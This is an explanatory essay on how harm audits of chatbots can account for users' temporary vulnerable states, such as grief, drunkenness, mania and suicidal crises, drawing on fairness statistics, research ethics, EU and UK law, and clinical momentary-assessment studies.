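# Vulnerability as a temporary state in audits of AI harm

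## What a temporary vulnerability is and what an audit counts

A temporary vulnerability is a condition, such as an acute crisis, intoxication, fresh grief or mania, that makes a person easier to harm while it lasts. People write to chatbots in all of these conditions, but researchers who audit chatbots for harm often sort users by lasting characteristics, such as age, sex or a diagnosis on file.

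Mara is an invented user, aged 41, who opens a general-purpose chatbot about five times a month. In January she is well and asks about tax forms and a holiday in Portugal. Her brother dies in mid-March. She sleeps badly for months, and some nights she asks the chatbot whether she could have saved him. One Saturday in April she drinks most of a bottle of wine and sends the chatbot 90 messages in three hours. In May her doctor records a diagnosis of depression. The worst of the grief lifts in August, and by winter she is calm and planning another holiday. Of her 60 conversations that year, 25 fall within the acute grief, including the drunken one.

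Suppose an auditor wants to know how the chatbot treats vulnerable users, and singles out minors, people over 65 and people with a psychiatric diagnosis. Mara is in neither age group, so whether she is included depends on whether her record shows a diagnosis when the auditor reads it. With records from January, the auditor singles out none of her conversations and misses the 25 that matter most. With records from December, the auditor singles out all 60, including those about tax forms, and averages the 25 with the other 35. Neither date lets the auditor separate the months when she was easy to harm from the rest.

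### States, labels and episodes

Mara's grief and her drunkenness are temporary states. Her age band and her diagnosis are fixed labels, which are categories that someone assigns to a person and keeps across conversations. An episode is one continuous stretch in a state, with a start and an end. Mara has two episodes that year, one of five months and, within it, one of a few hours. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues on philosophical grounds against relying on group labels alone. It describes the same pattern, in which a person who is not vulnerable in January may be vulnerable in March.

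Let u be a user and t a turn, meaning one message from the user or one reply from the chatbot. A fixed label G(u) depends only on the user, while a state S(u,t) also depends on the turn. An auditor who reads Mara's record in January uses G(Mara) = "41, no diagnosis" for every turn of the year. Over that year, S(Mara,t) changes from "calm" to "grieving", to "grieving and drunk" for one night, back to "grieving", and finally to "calm".

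Both assumptions have precedents in research on algorithmic fairness, which studies whether automated decisions treat people and groups equally. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) assumes for simplicity that a person's sensitive attribute never changes, but acknowledges that this is controversial because social categories have unstable boundaries. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) define group membership at a given time, so one person can belong to different groups at different times. Their examples are a job applicant who has grown older before reapplying and a bank customer who makes a payment from another continent while travelling. In such cases, a date of birth or a location is enough to identify the group. Grief and drunkenness leave no comparable entry in the data, which is much of the reason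 temporary states are difficult to audit.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which researchers classified chatbot users as "vulnerable" or "non-vulnerable" from a first-day survey of current mental health conditions, social health, loneliness, self-esteem and neuroticism. Across days 7, 14 and 21, the vulnerable group did not report greater social impacts from the chatbot than the non-vulnerable group (p = 0.40). Loneliness can change within three weeks, but the researchers kept the day 1 classification throughout. The result therefore leaves open whether vulnerability made no difference or whether some people had become vulnerable, or stopped being vulnerable, by the time the impacts were measured.

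### How a harm audit works

A harm audit is a systematic check of how often an AI system responds harmfully, and to whom. *AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit in general more strictly, as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. Independent assessors work apart from the team that built the system, so a company's count of its own distressed users would not qualify, although the company can use it to answer some of the same questions.

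The auditor collects real conversations or simulates them, labels the replies as harmful or not, and compares the harm rate between subgroups. A subgroup is a set of people, conversations or turns for which the auditor reports a separate result. The best-known comparison of this kind predates chatbots. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis systems on a diverse set of faces and found that IBM's misidentified the gender of dark-skinned women about 35% of the time, compared with 1% for light-skinned men. Fixed subgroup labels suited that test well because the relevant attributes did not change from one photograph to the next.

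Auditors of language models have mostly kept the design, writing prompts that hint at a demographic group, such as through a name or dialect, and measuring how the outputs differ. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, objects that this treats harm as static and uniform within a group, although both the system and the user's sense of what is harmful shift over months of use. Cha's argument concerns harms that users can recognise and report themselves. Someone who is drunk or manic may be unable to do that at the time, so an audit of temporary states will often need someone else to judge the replies.

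To move such an audit from labels to states, the auditor changes what goes into the denominator. The harm rate in a state s is

harm rate(s) = harmful replies sent while S(u,t) = s ÷ all replies sent while S(u,t) = s

Suppose the chatbot sends Mara 1,200 replies over the year. Of the 500 she receives during the acute grief, including the drunken night, 20 (4%) are harmful. Of the other 700, 7 (1%) are harmful. An auditor who knows only G(Mara) gets 27 out of 1,200, or about 2.3%, which was not the rate in either period.

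Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, use both kinds of sorting on about 47,000 turns of real conversation with GPT-4.1 and two companion chatbots, Character.AI and Replika. They use a language model, given up to four earlier turns for context, to assign each user message one of five codes: distress with an external trigger, internal distress, help-seeking, the expression of a significant belief, or not vulnerable. This sorting is close to S(u,t). The researchers also group users by gender, by age and by questionnaire scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness, and this grouping is G(u).

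The match is only approximate, because the codes describe what a message expresses. If Mara asks for a soup recipe ten days after the funeral, a coder would probably mark the message "not vulnerable", even though she would still be grieving. An auditor who wants to identify whole episodes has to connect the messages before and after the recipe request.

### People, conversations, turns and hours

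How common a temporary state looks depends on what the auditor counts. Mara's drunken night is one conversation out of 60, or 1.7%. It is 90 of the 1,200 messages she sent that year, or 7.5%. It is three of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.03%. If the auditor counts people who used the chatbot while drunk at least once in the year, Mara counts in full.

Published figures mix these units. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that counts users and an Anthropic estimate that counts conversations. Converting one into the other requires knowing how conversations are distributed across users. The meaning of "turn" also varies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which simulates users with psychiatric vulnerabilities, defines a turn as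 a user message together with the reply. The audit contains 810 conversations, 6,329 turns and 82,277 turn-level ratings, because a judge model scored each turn on 13 kinds of risk. The number of ratings therefore gives little indication of how many different situations the chatbot faced.

Chatbot audits seldom compare periods of time, but epidemiologists have a study design that does. *The Flares of Low back pain with Activity Research Study (FLAReS)* explains the case-crossover study, which researchers developed for exposures that come and go. They compare the period just before a bad event, here a flare of back pain, with other periods in the same person's life. Each person serves as their own control, so stable traits, such as sex or a lifelong illness, cannot explain the difference. An audit with this design would compare Mara's grieving months with her calm ones, rather than comparing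 her with somebody else, as an audit by label would.

### When one user writes more than the rest

The harm rate defined above weights every reply equally, so it gives more weight to users who write more. In this invented example, five people are in distress, and one of them writes far more than the others.

| User | Replies while in distress | Harmful replies | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10% |
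| B | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| C | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| D | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| E | 160 | 80 | 50% |

Weighted by turn, the harm rate is 84 out of 200, or 42%. Weighted by person, it is the average of the five rates in the last column, or 18%. If all of E's replies had been harmless, the person-weighted rate would be the higher of the two, at 8% compared with 2% by turn. The turn-weighted rate is the chance that a randomly chosen reply to someone in distress is harmful, which is what a company needs if it wants to cut the number of harmful replies. The person-weighted rate is the average share of harmful replies among those a distressed user receives, which is probably what a regulator needs to find out what users typically face. Its drawback is that a user with two replies, one of them harmful, enters the average at 50%. Neither rate covers people in crisis who never opened the chatbot.

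Medical statisticians know this problem from cluster randomised trials, in which whole hospitals or schools, rather than single patients, receive a treatment. In *CRT-Estimands Framework*, Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) imagine two clusters of 10 people where the treatment effect is 5, and two clusters of 100 people where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 if each person counts equally and 3 if each cluster does. Kahan and colleagues want researchers to specify the weighting as part of the trial's research question. They also allow a weighting by period, in which each month within a cluster counts the same. In a chatbot audit, each user is a cluster and the replies are its members, and an auditor could adapt the weighting by period to episodes.

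The choice makes no difference if heavy and light users experience harm at the same rate. Statisticians call cluster size informative when the outcome varies with it, and *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* explains that the two averages then generally differ.

There are good reasons to expect this with chatbots. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that people active on more days wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks, and that these differences appeared early. Individual habits hardly changed over the six months, so activity level behaves much like a fixed label. To stop heavy users from dominating the results, Hicke and Tomlinson average within each day, then over a user's days, then over users. They also warn that WildChat, a widely used public collection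 of chatbot conversations, over-represents heavy users. They did not measure harm, so the size of the distortion in a harm audit is unknown.

Conversation data can be extremely unbalanced. Moore and colleagues studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use, or whose families did. One log holds 121,415 of the 391,562 messages (31%) and another holds 125, so the main prevalence figures average over participants. In Chu and colleagues' Replika data, conversations have a mean length of 564 turns and a median of 30, so they base their conversation-level analyses on 47 conversations rather than 26,492 turns.

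### Scoring a distress classifier

Auditors can't observe S(u,t) directly. Human raters can infer it for a few hundred messages, but for a few hundred thousand, auditors use a distress classifier, which is software, now often a prompted language model, that labels a message or conversation for signs of distress or crisis. The ten messages below are invented, and a human rater's judgement is used in place of the true state.

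| Message | Human: distress? | Classifier: flag? |
|---|---|---|
| The funeral is Thursday and I can't stop shaking | Yes | Yes |
| What can I cook for six people? | No | No |
| I don't see the point of waking up tomorrow | Yes | Yes |
| This spreadsheet is killing me | No | Yes |
| Doesn't matter any more. What's the weather? | Yes | No |
| Put this email into French | No | No |
| Write a scene where the hero wants to die | No | Yes |
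| No sleep since Tuesday, feel AMAZING, booked 3 flights | Yes | Yes |
| How does a mortgage work? | No | No |
| Thanks, that fixed the bug | No | No |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 3 of 4 (0.75). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 4 of 6 (0.67). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are true cases, here 3 of 5 (0.60).

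Precision depends heavily on prevalence, here the share of all messages that are true cases. If the same classifier processes 1,000 messages of which only 10 show distress, it correctly flags seven or eight of those 10 and wrongly flags 330 of the other 990. Its precision drops to about 2%, while its sensitivity and specificity don't change.

Kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for chance. The human and the classifier agree on 7 of the 10 messages, or 0.70. The human says yes to 4 messages and the classifier to 5, so raters answering at random at those rates would both say yes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 of the time and both say no 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the time, for a total agreement of 0.50. Kappa divides the raters' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement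 expected by chance. In Hicke and Tomlinson's study, two people judging whether a chatbot had completed the user's task agreed on 62% of the conversations, but kappa was only 0.25.

The language model that Chu and colleagues used agreed with the two human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. Its kappa was 0.70 with one coder and 0.59 with the other, while the coders' kappa with each other was 0.66. Kappa measures only agreement, so these figures don't show that the model or the coders judged the user's state correctly.

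All these scores depend on which messages the auditor checks. Moore and colleagues had a language model look for 28 kinds of content, from chatbot flattery to suicidal thoughts. For each kind, they compared the model's labels with those of human raters on ten messages the model had flagged and ten drawn at random. Sensitivity was 0.96 and precision 0.61 on all 560 messages, but 0.76 and 0.39 on the 280 random ones, where the precision figure is based on only 49 flags. The lower sensitivity is expected, because the other 280 messages had all been flagged and so could not include cases the model missed.

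## Arguments for and against listing vulnerable groups

The auditor who missed Mara's worst months used a list of vulnerable groups. Such lists come from medical research, where ethics committees use them to decide which volunteers need extra protection. Bioethicists were debating these lists long before chatbot audits began.

### Group lists in research ethics

A US national commission set the pattern for listing vulnerable groups in 1979 with the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on people. Its examples were "racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick, and the institutionalized". Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, find several separate worries behind that list: a volunteer may be unable to give informed consent, easy to coerce or exploit, or more likely to come to harm. The commission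 did not explain how these relate. The lists have grown since. Findley et al. (2024), in *Vulnerability in research ethics*, coded all 355 official documents that govern social and behavioural research in the 107 countries with such rules, and counted 68 distinct categories of vulnerability.

Carol Levine and five colleagues made the best-known case against the lists in 2004. As Rogers and colleagues summarise the debate, critics find the lists too broad because nearly everyone now belongs to some listed group, so an ethics committee learns little from membership about what a particular person needs. Critics also find them too narrow because they treat vulnerability as a question about consent. A volunteer who fully understands the consent form can still be harmed by a dangerous protocol, a researcher with a conflict of interest or a badly run institution.

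In an interview for *Group questions value of vulnerability designation* (2005), Levine said that two people in the same listed group may differ widely in how well they understand a study's risks. Her group proposed examining the study more closely and the volunteer's category less. A committee would give "special scrutiny" to any study that tests a new kind of intervention in humans for the first time, that carries a credible risk of significant harm with no direct medical benefit to offset it, or that raises ethical questions on which experts disagree. The extra protection would cover everyone who enrols. The equivalent for chatbots would be to audit a product more strictly because of what it does, such as retaining intimate disclosures for months, regardless of who uses it.

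Being listed as vulnerable has also disadvantaged people. *Social Media Recruitment as a Potential Trigger for Vulnerability* quotes international research guidelines from 2016 on how keeping children and pregnant women out of studies for their own protection left doctors knowing less about how to prevent and treat the diseases that affect these groups.

### Layers, sources and states

In 2009 the philosopher Florencia Luna proposed thinking of vulnerability as a set of layers instead of a label. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells her example of a woman who is not vulnerable merely as a woman, but becomes so in a country that restricts women's reproductive rights. If she is also poor and illiterate, she has layers that a rich, educated woman in the same country does not. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* quotes Luna as writing that layers "may be acquired, as well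 as removed, one by one". *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* describes a later version of the theory, in which a layer is a disposition that may lie dormant until something triggers it. Mara acquires one layer when her brother dies and another on the night she drinks. She loses the second by the next day and most of the first by August.

In *Vulnerability*, Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013) sort vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and depending on other people, and it varies with age, health and disability. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, and it can be short-term, intermittent or enduring. A flood that destroys a family's home may leave them vulnerable for a few weeks if they have insurance and government help, and for many years if they have neither. Some situational vulnerability is pathogenic, meaning it arises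 from abuse, injustice or a protective measure that makes things worse.

*Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, by DiPaola and Calo, describes a case that looks like pathogenic vulnerability of the last sort. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop collecting Italian users' data, because minors were receiving inappropriate messages. The company apparently responded by ending erotic conversation for everyone. Some adults had formed romantic attachments to their chatbots, and they took the change so badly that Replika posted information about suicide prevention. It later restored the feature for those who had come to rely on it. The measure was meant to protect minors, a listed group, but it also hurt adults who were not on any list.

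Mackenzie and colleagues also distinguish dispositional vulnerability, which is potential, from occurrent vulnerability, which is actual and calls for action now. All fertile women are dispositionally vulnerable to dangerous complications in childbirth. Whether a particular pregnant woman is occurrently vulnerable depends on factors such as her health, income and access to a hospital.

The distinction between dispositional and occurrent vulnerability explains much of what goes wrong with labels in an audit. Mara's diagnosis of depression records a disposition at best, while the auditor wants to know when she was actually easy to harm. A temporary state is an occurrent vulnerability that ends, but not all occurrent vulnerabilities do. A person with dementia, for example, may need safe accommodation for the rest of their life.

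### Group lists applied to chatbots

Xu and colleagues applied these arguments to chatbots in October 2026, raising three objections to rules triggered by group membership alone. One is that the list never ends, because the bereaved, caregivers, refugees and people with low health literacy all have a good claim to be included alongside minors, older adults and psychiatric patients. Another is that the entries overlap. Xu and colleagues imagine a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If a chatbot applies the strictest rule that fits, the people with the most vulnerabilities get the most restrictions. If it applies the first rule that matches, the protection they get is arbitrary.

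Another objection is that companies establish group membership once, at registration or an age check, while vulnerability changes over time and from topic to topic. Someone who is hard to mislead about facts may still be easy to draw into an attachment. The remaining objection is moral, because classifying a woman as fragile can stigmatise her, and it gives others an excuse to override her own account of what she needs. An articulate user who is in trouble but matches no entry on the list gets the least protection. Users also learn which disclosures bring restrictions, so a rule that depends on disclosure is easy to evade.

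They think treating everyone alike is no better. A chatbot that refused all talk of self-harm, or removed the warmth from every reply, would take support away from isolated people who benefit from it, and some of them would move to less regulated products.

Instead of the group, Xu and colleagues propose the "vulnerability situation", a combination of four elements that makes an empathic reply more likely to do serious harm. The elements are the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the pattern of the relationship, and the product's technical and institutional setting. Mara's night has something of each. She is grieving and drunk, she asks whether she could have saved her brother, she sends a message every two minutes, and the chatbot is available for as long as she wants to go on.

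They describe five types of situation, according to what the user stands to lose.

| Type | What is at stake | How an empathic reply can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Bodily safety | It soothes the user, who then delays getting help |
| Emotional | Control over one's emotions | It mirrors the distress or reassures endlessly, and the distress grows |
| Cognitive | Sound beliefs | It agrees with a false belief, and the user takes the agreement as evidence |
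| Autonomy | Making one's own decisions | It steers the user's decision or takes it over |
| Relational | Ties to other people | It deepens an attachment that crowds out human contact |

One conversation can belong to several types. A manic user who wants help moving his savings into a scheme only he understands would fit both the cognitive and autonomy types. A drunk user who has just swallowed sleeping pills would fit the physical type, and a kind, unhurried reply could be the most dangerous one.

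An auditor can't use this definition unchanged, because the pattern of the relationship depends partly on the chatbot. Suppose a new version of a companion chatbot encourages users to confide in nobody else. More users would then enter relational situations, and the harm rate within those situations could stay the same while total harm rose. An auditor avoids this problem by defining the state by the user's condition alone, as S(u,t) does, and counting changes in the relationship as outcomes.

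Two parts of the proposal are also in tension. Xu and colleagues want each assessment to expire with the situation, so that a chatbot never keeps a lasting classification of its user. Yet they say that the relational type is visible only across many conversations. It is hard to see how a chatbot could follow a growing attachment for months without, in effect, classifying the person. They also acknowledge that their framework sets out what chatbots should do, and that current systems cannot reliably recognise situations.

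### What a group average hides

An invented example illustrates the case against labels. A chatbot sends 400,000 replies. Five per cent of its users have a diagnosis on file, and they write as much as everyone else. They are in crisis for 2% of their turns, compared with 0.5% for other users. Whether or not the user has a diagnosis, 1% of replies are harmful when the user is calm and 10% when the user is in crisis.

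| Users | Replies | Replies in crisis | Harmful replies, calm | Harmful replies, crisis | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 20,000 | 400 | 196 | 40 | 1.18% |
| No diagnosis | 380,000 | 1,900 | 3,781 | 190 | 1.045% |

An auditor who compared users with and without a diagnosis would correctly report that the chatbot treats the two groups almost alike. But this comparison would not show that the chatbot is ten times as likely to harm a user in crisis as a calm one. Users without a diagnosis also receive 1,900 of the 2,300 replies to users in crisis, or about 83%.

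The arithmetic behind this is simple. If p is the share of a group's replies that arrive during a crisis, then

group harm rate = 1% + p × (10% − 1%)

The gap between two groups is therefore the difference in p multiplied by nine percentage points. Here p differs by only 1.5 percentage points, so the gap is 0.135 percentage points. The gap is small because crises are rare in both groups and calm replies far outnumber them.

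A gap this small is also hard to detect. The auditor would need about 95,000 replies from each group, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions with a 5% significance level, 80% power and independent replies. That is almost five times as many as the users with a diagnosis received. About 100 replies from each state would be enough to detect the difference between calm and crisis. But replies from a crisis are hard to find, because a random sample would need about 17,000 replies to include 100 of them, and someone would have to recognise those 100.

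The same numbers would apply to a company that used the label to decide whom to protect. If it made every reply to a diagnosed user in crisis harmless, it would prevent 40 of the 230 harmful crisis replies, or 17%. To reach those 400 crisis replies, it would also have to apply its special rules to 19,600 replies to diagnosed users who were calm.

### What group labels do well

The example favors the critics because it assumes that crises are only four times as common among people with a diagnosis. If diagnosed users were in crisis for 9.5% of their turns, 19 times the share for everyone else, half of all crisis replies would go to them, and the label would be a much better guide to who is in crisis. Some groups do have more episodes than others, and how many more has to be measured.

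An audit that sorts only by state can miss unequal treatment of groups. Suppose, changing the example again, that the chatbot gives people with a diagnosis worse advice even when they are well, so that 3% of the replies they get when calm are harmful instead of 1%. An auditor who sorted only by state would find harm rates of 1.1% in calm turns and 10% in crisis, but would not see that people with a diagnosis received harmful replies three times as often as others when calm. Discrimination often follows this pattern because it depends on who a person is, or seems to be, regardless of their current state.

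Rogers and colleagues give the example of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples in Australia, whose ill health follows from a long history of dispossession, poverty and discrimination, and then leads to further disability and poverty. An auditor could not learn that history from signs of distress in a message. People who belong to several such groups may also face discrimination that people in only one of them do not, as *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research* points out, so an auditor may need to report combinations of labels.

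Other risks never show in a conversation. Xu and colleagues concede this for minors. They worry most that thousands of ordinary, pleasant exchanges may teach a child what to expect from a relationship before the child can question it. No message in the log would look alarming, so a company could identify the risk only from the user's age.

Labels also exist before the conversation starts, when a distress classifier has nothing to analyze. It is far easier for a regulator to check whether a company followed a rule about under-18s than one about people in despair. Ranchordas and Beck share the worry that labels miss how fluid vulnerability is, but they grant that labels are practical for policy. Levine herself, in *Group questions value of vulnerability designation*, denied wanting to abandon special protection for groups. She supported the existing rules for children and wanted clearer ones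 for research on people with mental illness.

### A label as prior information

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Xu and colleagues keep the group label as a prior, which raises the level of protection before the conversation has provided any evidence. They also let the label count later, so that a referral to professional help that is optional for most users becomes mandatory for some. But they reject letting the label alone decide what to do. In their view, that should depend on the situation, with groups indicating where to look.

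Probability theory gives "prior" an exact meaning, and the example can show it. Suppose a distress classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 in both groups, and it flags a message. For a user with a diagnosis, the probability of a crisis was 2% before the flag. Afterwards it is

(0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 ÷ 0.065, or about 25%

By the same calculation, a flag raises the probability of a crisis from 0.5% to about 7% for a user without a diagnosis. A diagnosis label therefore more than triples the probability that the flag is right. Without a flag, the probability of a crisis is below 1% in either group, so the label alone would be a poor reason to change how the chatbot replies.

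With the same figures, a prior can easily turn back into a gate. If the company decides to act whenever the probability of a crisis exceeds 10%, it will act on every flagged message from users with a diagnosis and on none from other users. The 1,900 crisis turns from users without a diagnosis would again get no protection, even though no rule mentions a list. A threshold of 5% would cover flagged messages from both groups, but it would also cause many more false alarms. An auditor should therefore ask to see the threshold, because it determines whether a label works as a prior or as a gate.

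An auditor can use the label in a similar way when drawing a sample. Among 1,000 random replies to users with a diagnosis, about 20 would come from a crisis, compared with five among 1,000 replies to other users. Sampling the first group more heavily lets the auditor find crises while reviewing fewer replies. The auditor still has to sample the second group, because most crises occur there and the chatbot may respond to them differently. Reporting calm and crisis turns separately for each group gives four harm rates instead of two, and would show both the tenfold difference between states and the threefold difference between groups.

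### Two legal definitions

Lawmakers have to define vulnerability in terms that a company can follow. DiPaola and Calo observe that the law mostly treats vulnerability as a status that a person either has or lacks. They imagine an adult man who goes through a trauma and turns to alcohol. He is often easy to exploit, but he belongs to no legally protected group, so if he becomes attached to a chatbot, no special safeguard applies.

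Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, comes close to listing vulnerable groups. It prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts the person's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, read the three sources as a complete list. The Act uses the definition of disability from an earlier EU directive on accessibility, which covers long-term impairments. For social and economic situations, the only examples in the Act's preamble are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities.

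Galli and Novelli found it unclear whether a passing situation, such as temporary unemployment, could count as a vulnerability. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, it can, but experiences that anyone may have, such as loneliness, are excluded, so bereavement would probably be excluded too. The ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a) still protects bereaved or drunk users, because it does not depend on belonging to a group.

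The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, uses a much more open definition. Its 2021 guidance defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The FCA groups these circumstances into health, life events (such as bereavement, job loss or the end of a relationship), resilience and capability. The guidance covers only financial services. It also describes how firms should treat customers, whereas the EU provision bans a practice, and a broad definition is easier to accept for a duty of care than for a ban.

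Neither text mentions a drunk or manic chatbot user, so the table below is an interpretation.

| Adult user | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | FCA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Newly bereaved | Probably not covered | Covered as a life event |
| Drunk for one night | Not covered, unless the drinking is part of a long-term impairment | Not named, but the general definition could apply; addiction counts under health |
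| Manic | Covered if the mania belongs to a lasting disorder; doubtful for a single episode, such as one that a medicine causes | Covered under health |

Under the AI Act, a manic adult counts as vulnerable because of his lasting disorder, not the mania itself, so he has the same status in a month when he is well. The law applies this fixed label even when the danger comes from the temporary state.

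Galli and Novelli suggest a way to widen the Act without amending it. They would treat a person's interaction with an AI system as itself a "specific social situation", since it has the roles, goals, setting and language by which social psychologists define one. Vulnerability would then depend on the system's design, including its purpose, its autonomy and how human it seems. This reading would cover adults who are drunk or bereaved, but also everyone else who uses a chatbot. It would therefore invite the criticism made of research ethics that a category is not useful for protecting particular people if it includes everyone.

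An auditor who adopted the FCA's wider definition would still have to decide when a vulnerability ends. The guidance counts bereavement as a life event but sets no end date for a bereaved customer's vulnerability. Without one, the auditor cannot tell which of Mara's conversations took place while she was vulnerable.

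## Clinical measurements of how long vulnerable states last

To decide which of Mara's conversations happened while she was vulnerable, an auditor needs to know how long each vulnerable state is likely to last. Clinical researchers have timed suicidal thoughts most closely, by asking people about them many times a day. For drunkenness, mania and grief, an auditor has to rely mostly on pharmacology and the diagnostic manuals.

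### Asking people in the moment

In ecological momentary assessment, a phone app asks participants a few short questions several times a day, usually at random times, about how they feel right then. Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Miss the Moment*, reviewed 23 such studies of suicidal thoughts and behaviour, which typically lasted two weeks and sent five prompts a day. People report thoughts in the moment that they leave out later. In one of the studies, 71% of adolescents reported suicidal thoughts through their phones, but only 45% did so in an interview afterwards. For the same reason, an auditor who asked chatbot users in December about their crises of the past year would probably miss many of those crises.

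Repeated answers also let researchers separate differences between people's average scores (between-person variance) from changes in each person's scores over time (within-person variance).

Suppose Ben rates his distress at 2, 4, 2 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and Chloe rates hers at 6, 8, 6 and 8. Their averages are 3 and 7, each two points from the overall average of 5, so the between-person variance is 2² = 4. Every rating is one point from that person's own average, so the within-person variance is 1² = 1. Researchers call the between-person share the intraclass correlation:

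between-person variance ÷ (between-person variance + within-person variance) = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.80

The within-person share is the remaining 0.20. In practice researchers estimate both parts with a statistical model, but the idea is the same.

The intraclass correlation is the largest share of the variation that a fixed label can explain. A label G(u) has the same value at every prompt, so it cannot explain changes within a person. In this example, even a label that captured every stable difference between people would explain only 80% of the variation. A real label, such as a diagnosis, would explain less because people who share it still differ from each other.

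### Estimates for suicidal thoughts

Estimates of the within-person share of variation in suicidal thoughts range from a quarter to more than four-fifths. *Predicting suicidal ideation by interpersonal variables, hopelessness and depression in real-time* (Hallensleben, Glaesmer and colleagues, 2018) followed 74 adults in hospital with depression, who answered up to ten prompts a day for six days. The questions separated passive suicidal thoughts, such as feeling that life is not worth living, from active thoughts of ending one's life. The within-person share in that study was 25% for passive thoughts and 36% for active ones, according to *Do Feelings of Defeat and Entrapment Change over Time?* (Stenzel, Höller and colleagues, 2020).

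In *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents*, Großmann, Lühr and colleagues (2026) asked 51 inpatients aged 12 to 18 in three German psychiatric hospitals the same four questions about suicidal ideation seven times a day for a week. Differences between adolescents accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, and changes within individual adolescents accounted for 42%. The total score, which could range from 4 to 20, changed by more than four points from one set of answers to the next 14% of the time and by more than eight points 2% of the time. Some adolescents' scores hardly changed all week.

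The highest estimate of the within-person share of variance comes from Porras-Segovia, Pérez-Balaguer and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect*. They followed 99 outpatients in Madrid for six months, prompting them once a day. All the patients had attempted suicide or needed emergency care for suicidal intentions in the month before they joined. The intraclass correlation was 0.17, so about 83% of the variance was within persons. The average level of suicidal thoughts showed no significant trend over the six months, so a steady recovery of the whole group cannot explain this figure.

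Large changes can happen within a day. Kivelä and colleagues describe a study with four prompts a day. About a third of the ratings differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation, typically within four to eight hours.

### Why the estimates differ

Age may be part of the explanation. Großmann and colleagues compare their result with earlier work and find within-person shares of 25% to 33% in studies of adults, but 42% to 56% in studies of adolescents and young adults. Age can't be all of it, because the Madrid patients were about 40 on average and had the highest share of all.

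The length of a study also matters, because a state that outlasts the study looks like a permanent difference between people. Suppose Mara rates her grief at 7 or 8 every day for a week in May, and at 1 or 2 every day for a week in November. Researchers who followed her only in May would record a steady, high score and count her grief as between-person variance. Researchers who followed her in both weeks would count it as within-person variance.

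Longer studies don't always find more change within persons. Stenzel and colleagues cite two year-long studies of entrapment, the feeling of being unable to escape a situation or cope with it. Half the variance was within persons in one study, but most of it was between persons in the other.

The Madrid figure also depends on which questions the app asked. To avoid tiring patients, the app drew questions at random from a pool that included five about suicidal thoughts. Some questions in the pool asked about the present moment and others about the last 24 hours or the past few days. If a patient would answer two of these questions differently at the same moment, switching between them adds within-person variance even if the patient hasn't changed. So 83% is probably too high an estimate of how much the thoughts themselves varied.

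The within-person share of variation would be close to zero, apart from measurement error, if vulnerability to suicidal thoughts were purely a fixed trait, and close to 100% if it were purely a passing state. None of these estimates is near either end. Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2024), in *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation*, prompted 82 adults four times a day for three weeks and found shares of 30% for passive thoughts and 33% for active ones.

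Even the tendency to fluctuate can be a lasting trait. The 2022 review cites a study in which the size of a person's fluctuations was much the same 24 months later. In the 2024 study, Kivelä and colleagues sorted participants into three profiles by how frequent, intense and changeable their suicidal thoughts were. People in the two profiles with more intense and changeable thoughts were more likely to attempt suicide in the following year. However, only 36 people had enough data for this comparison, and seven of them made an attempt.

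These results fit fluid vulnerability theory, which *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* summarises as acute risk arising against a background of chronic vulnerability. A label can help an auditor identify who is likely to have episodes, which is the role Xu and colleagues give it, but only repeated measurement can show when an episode happens.

### How long a severe spell lasts

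The within-person share does not measure how long a state lasts. If Ben had answered 2, 2, 4 and 4 instead of 2, 4, 2 and 4, his variance would be the same, but he would have had one lasting change instead of several brief ones.

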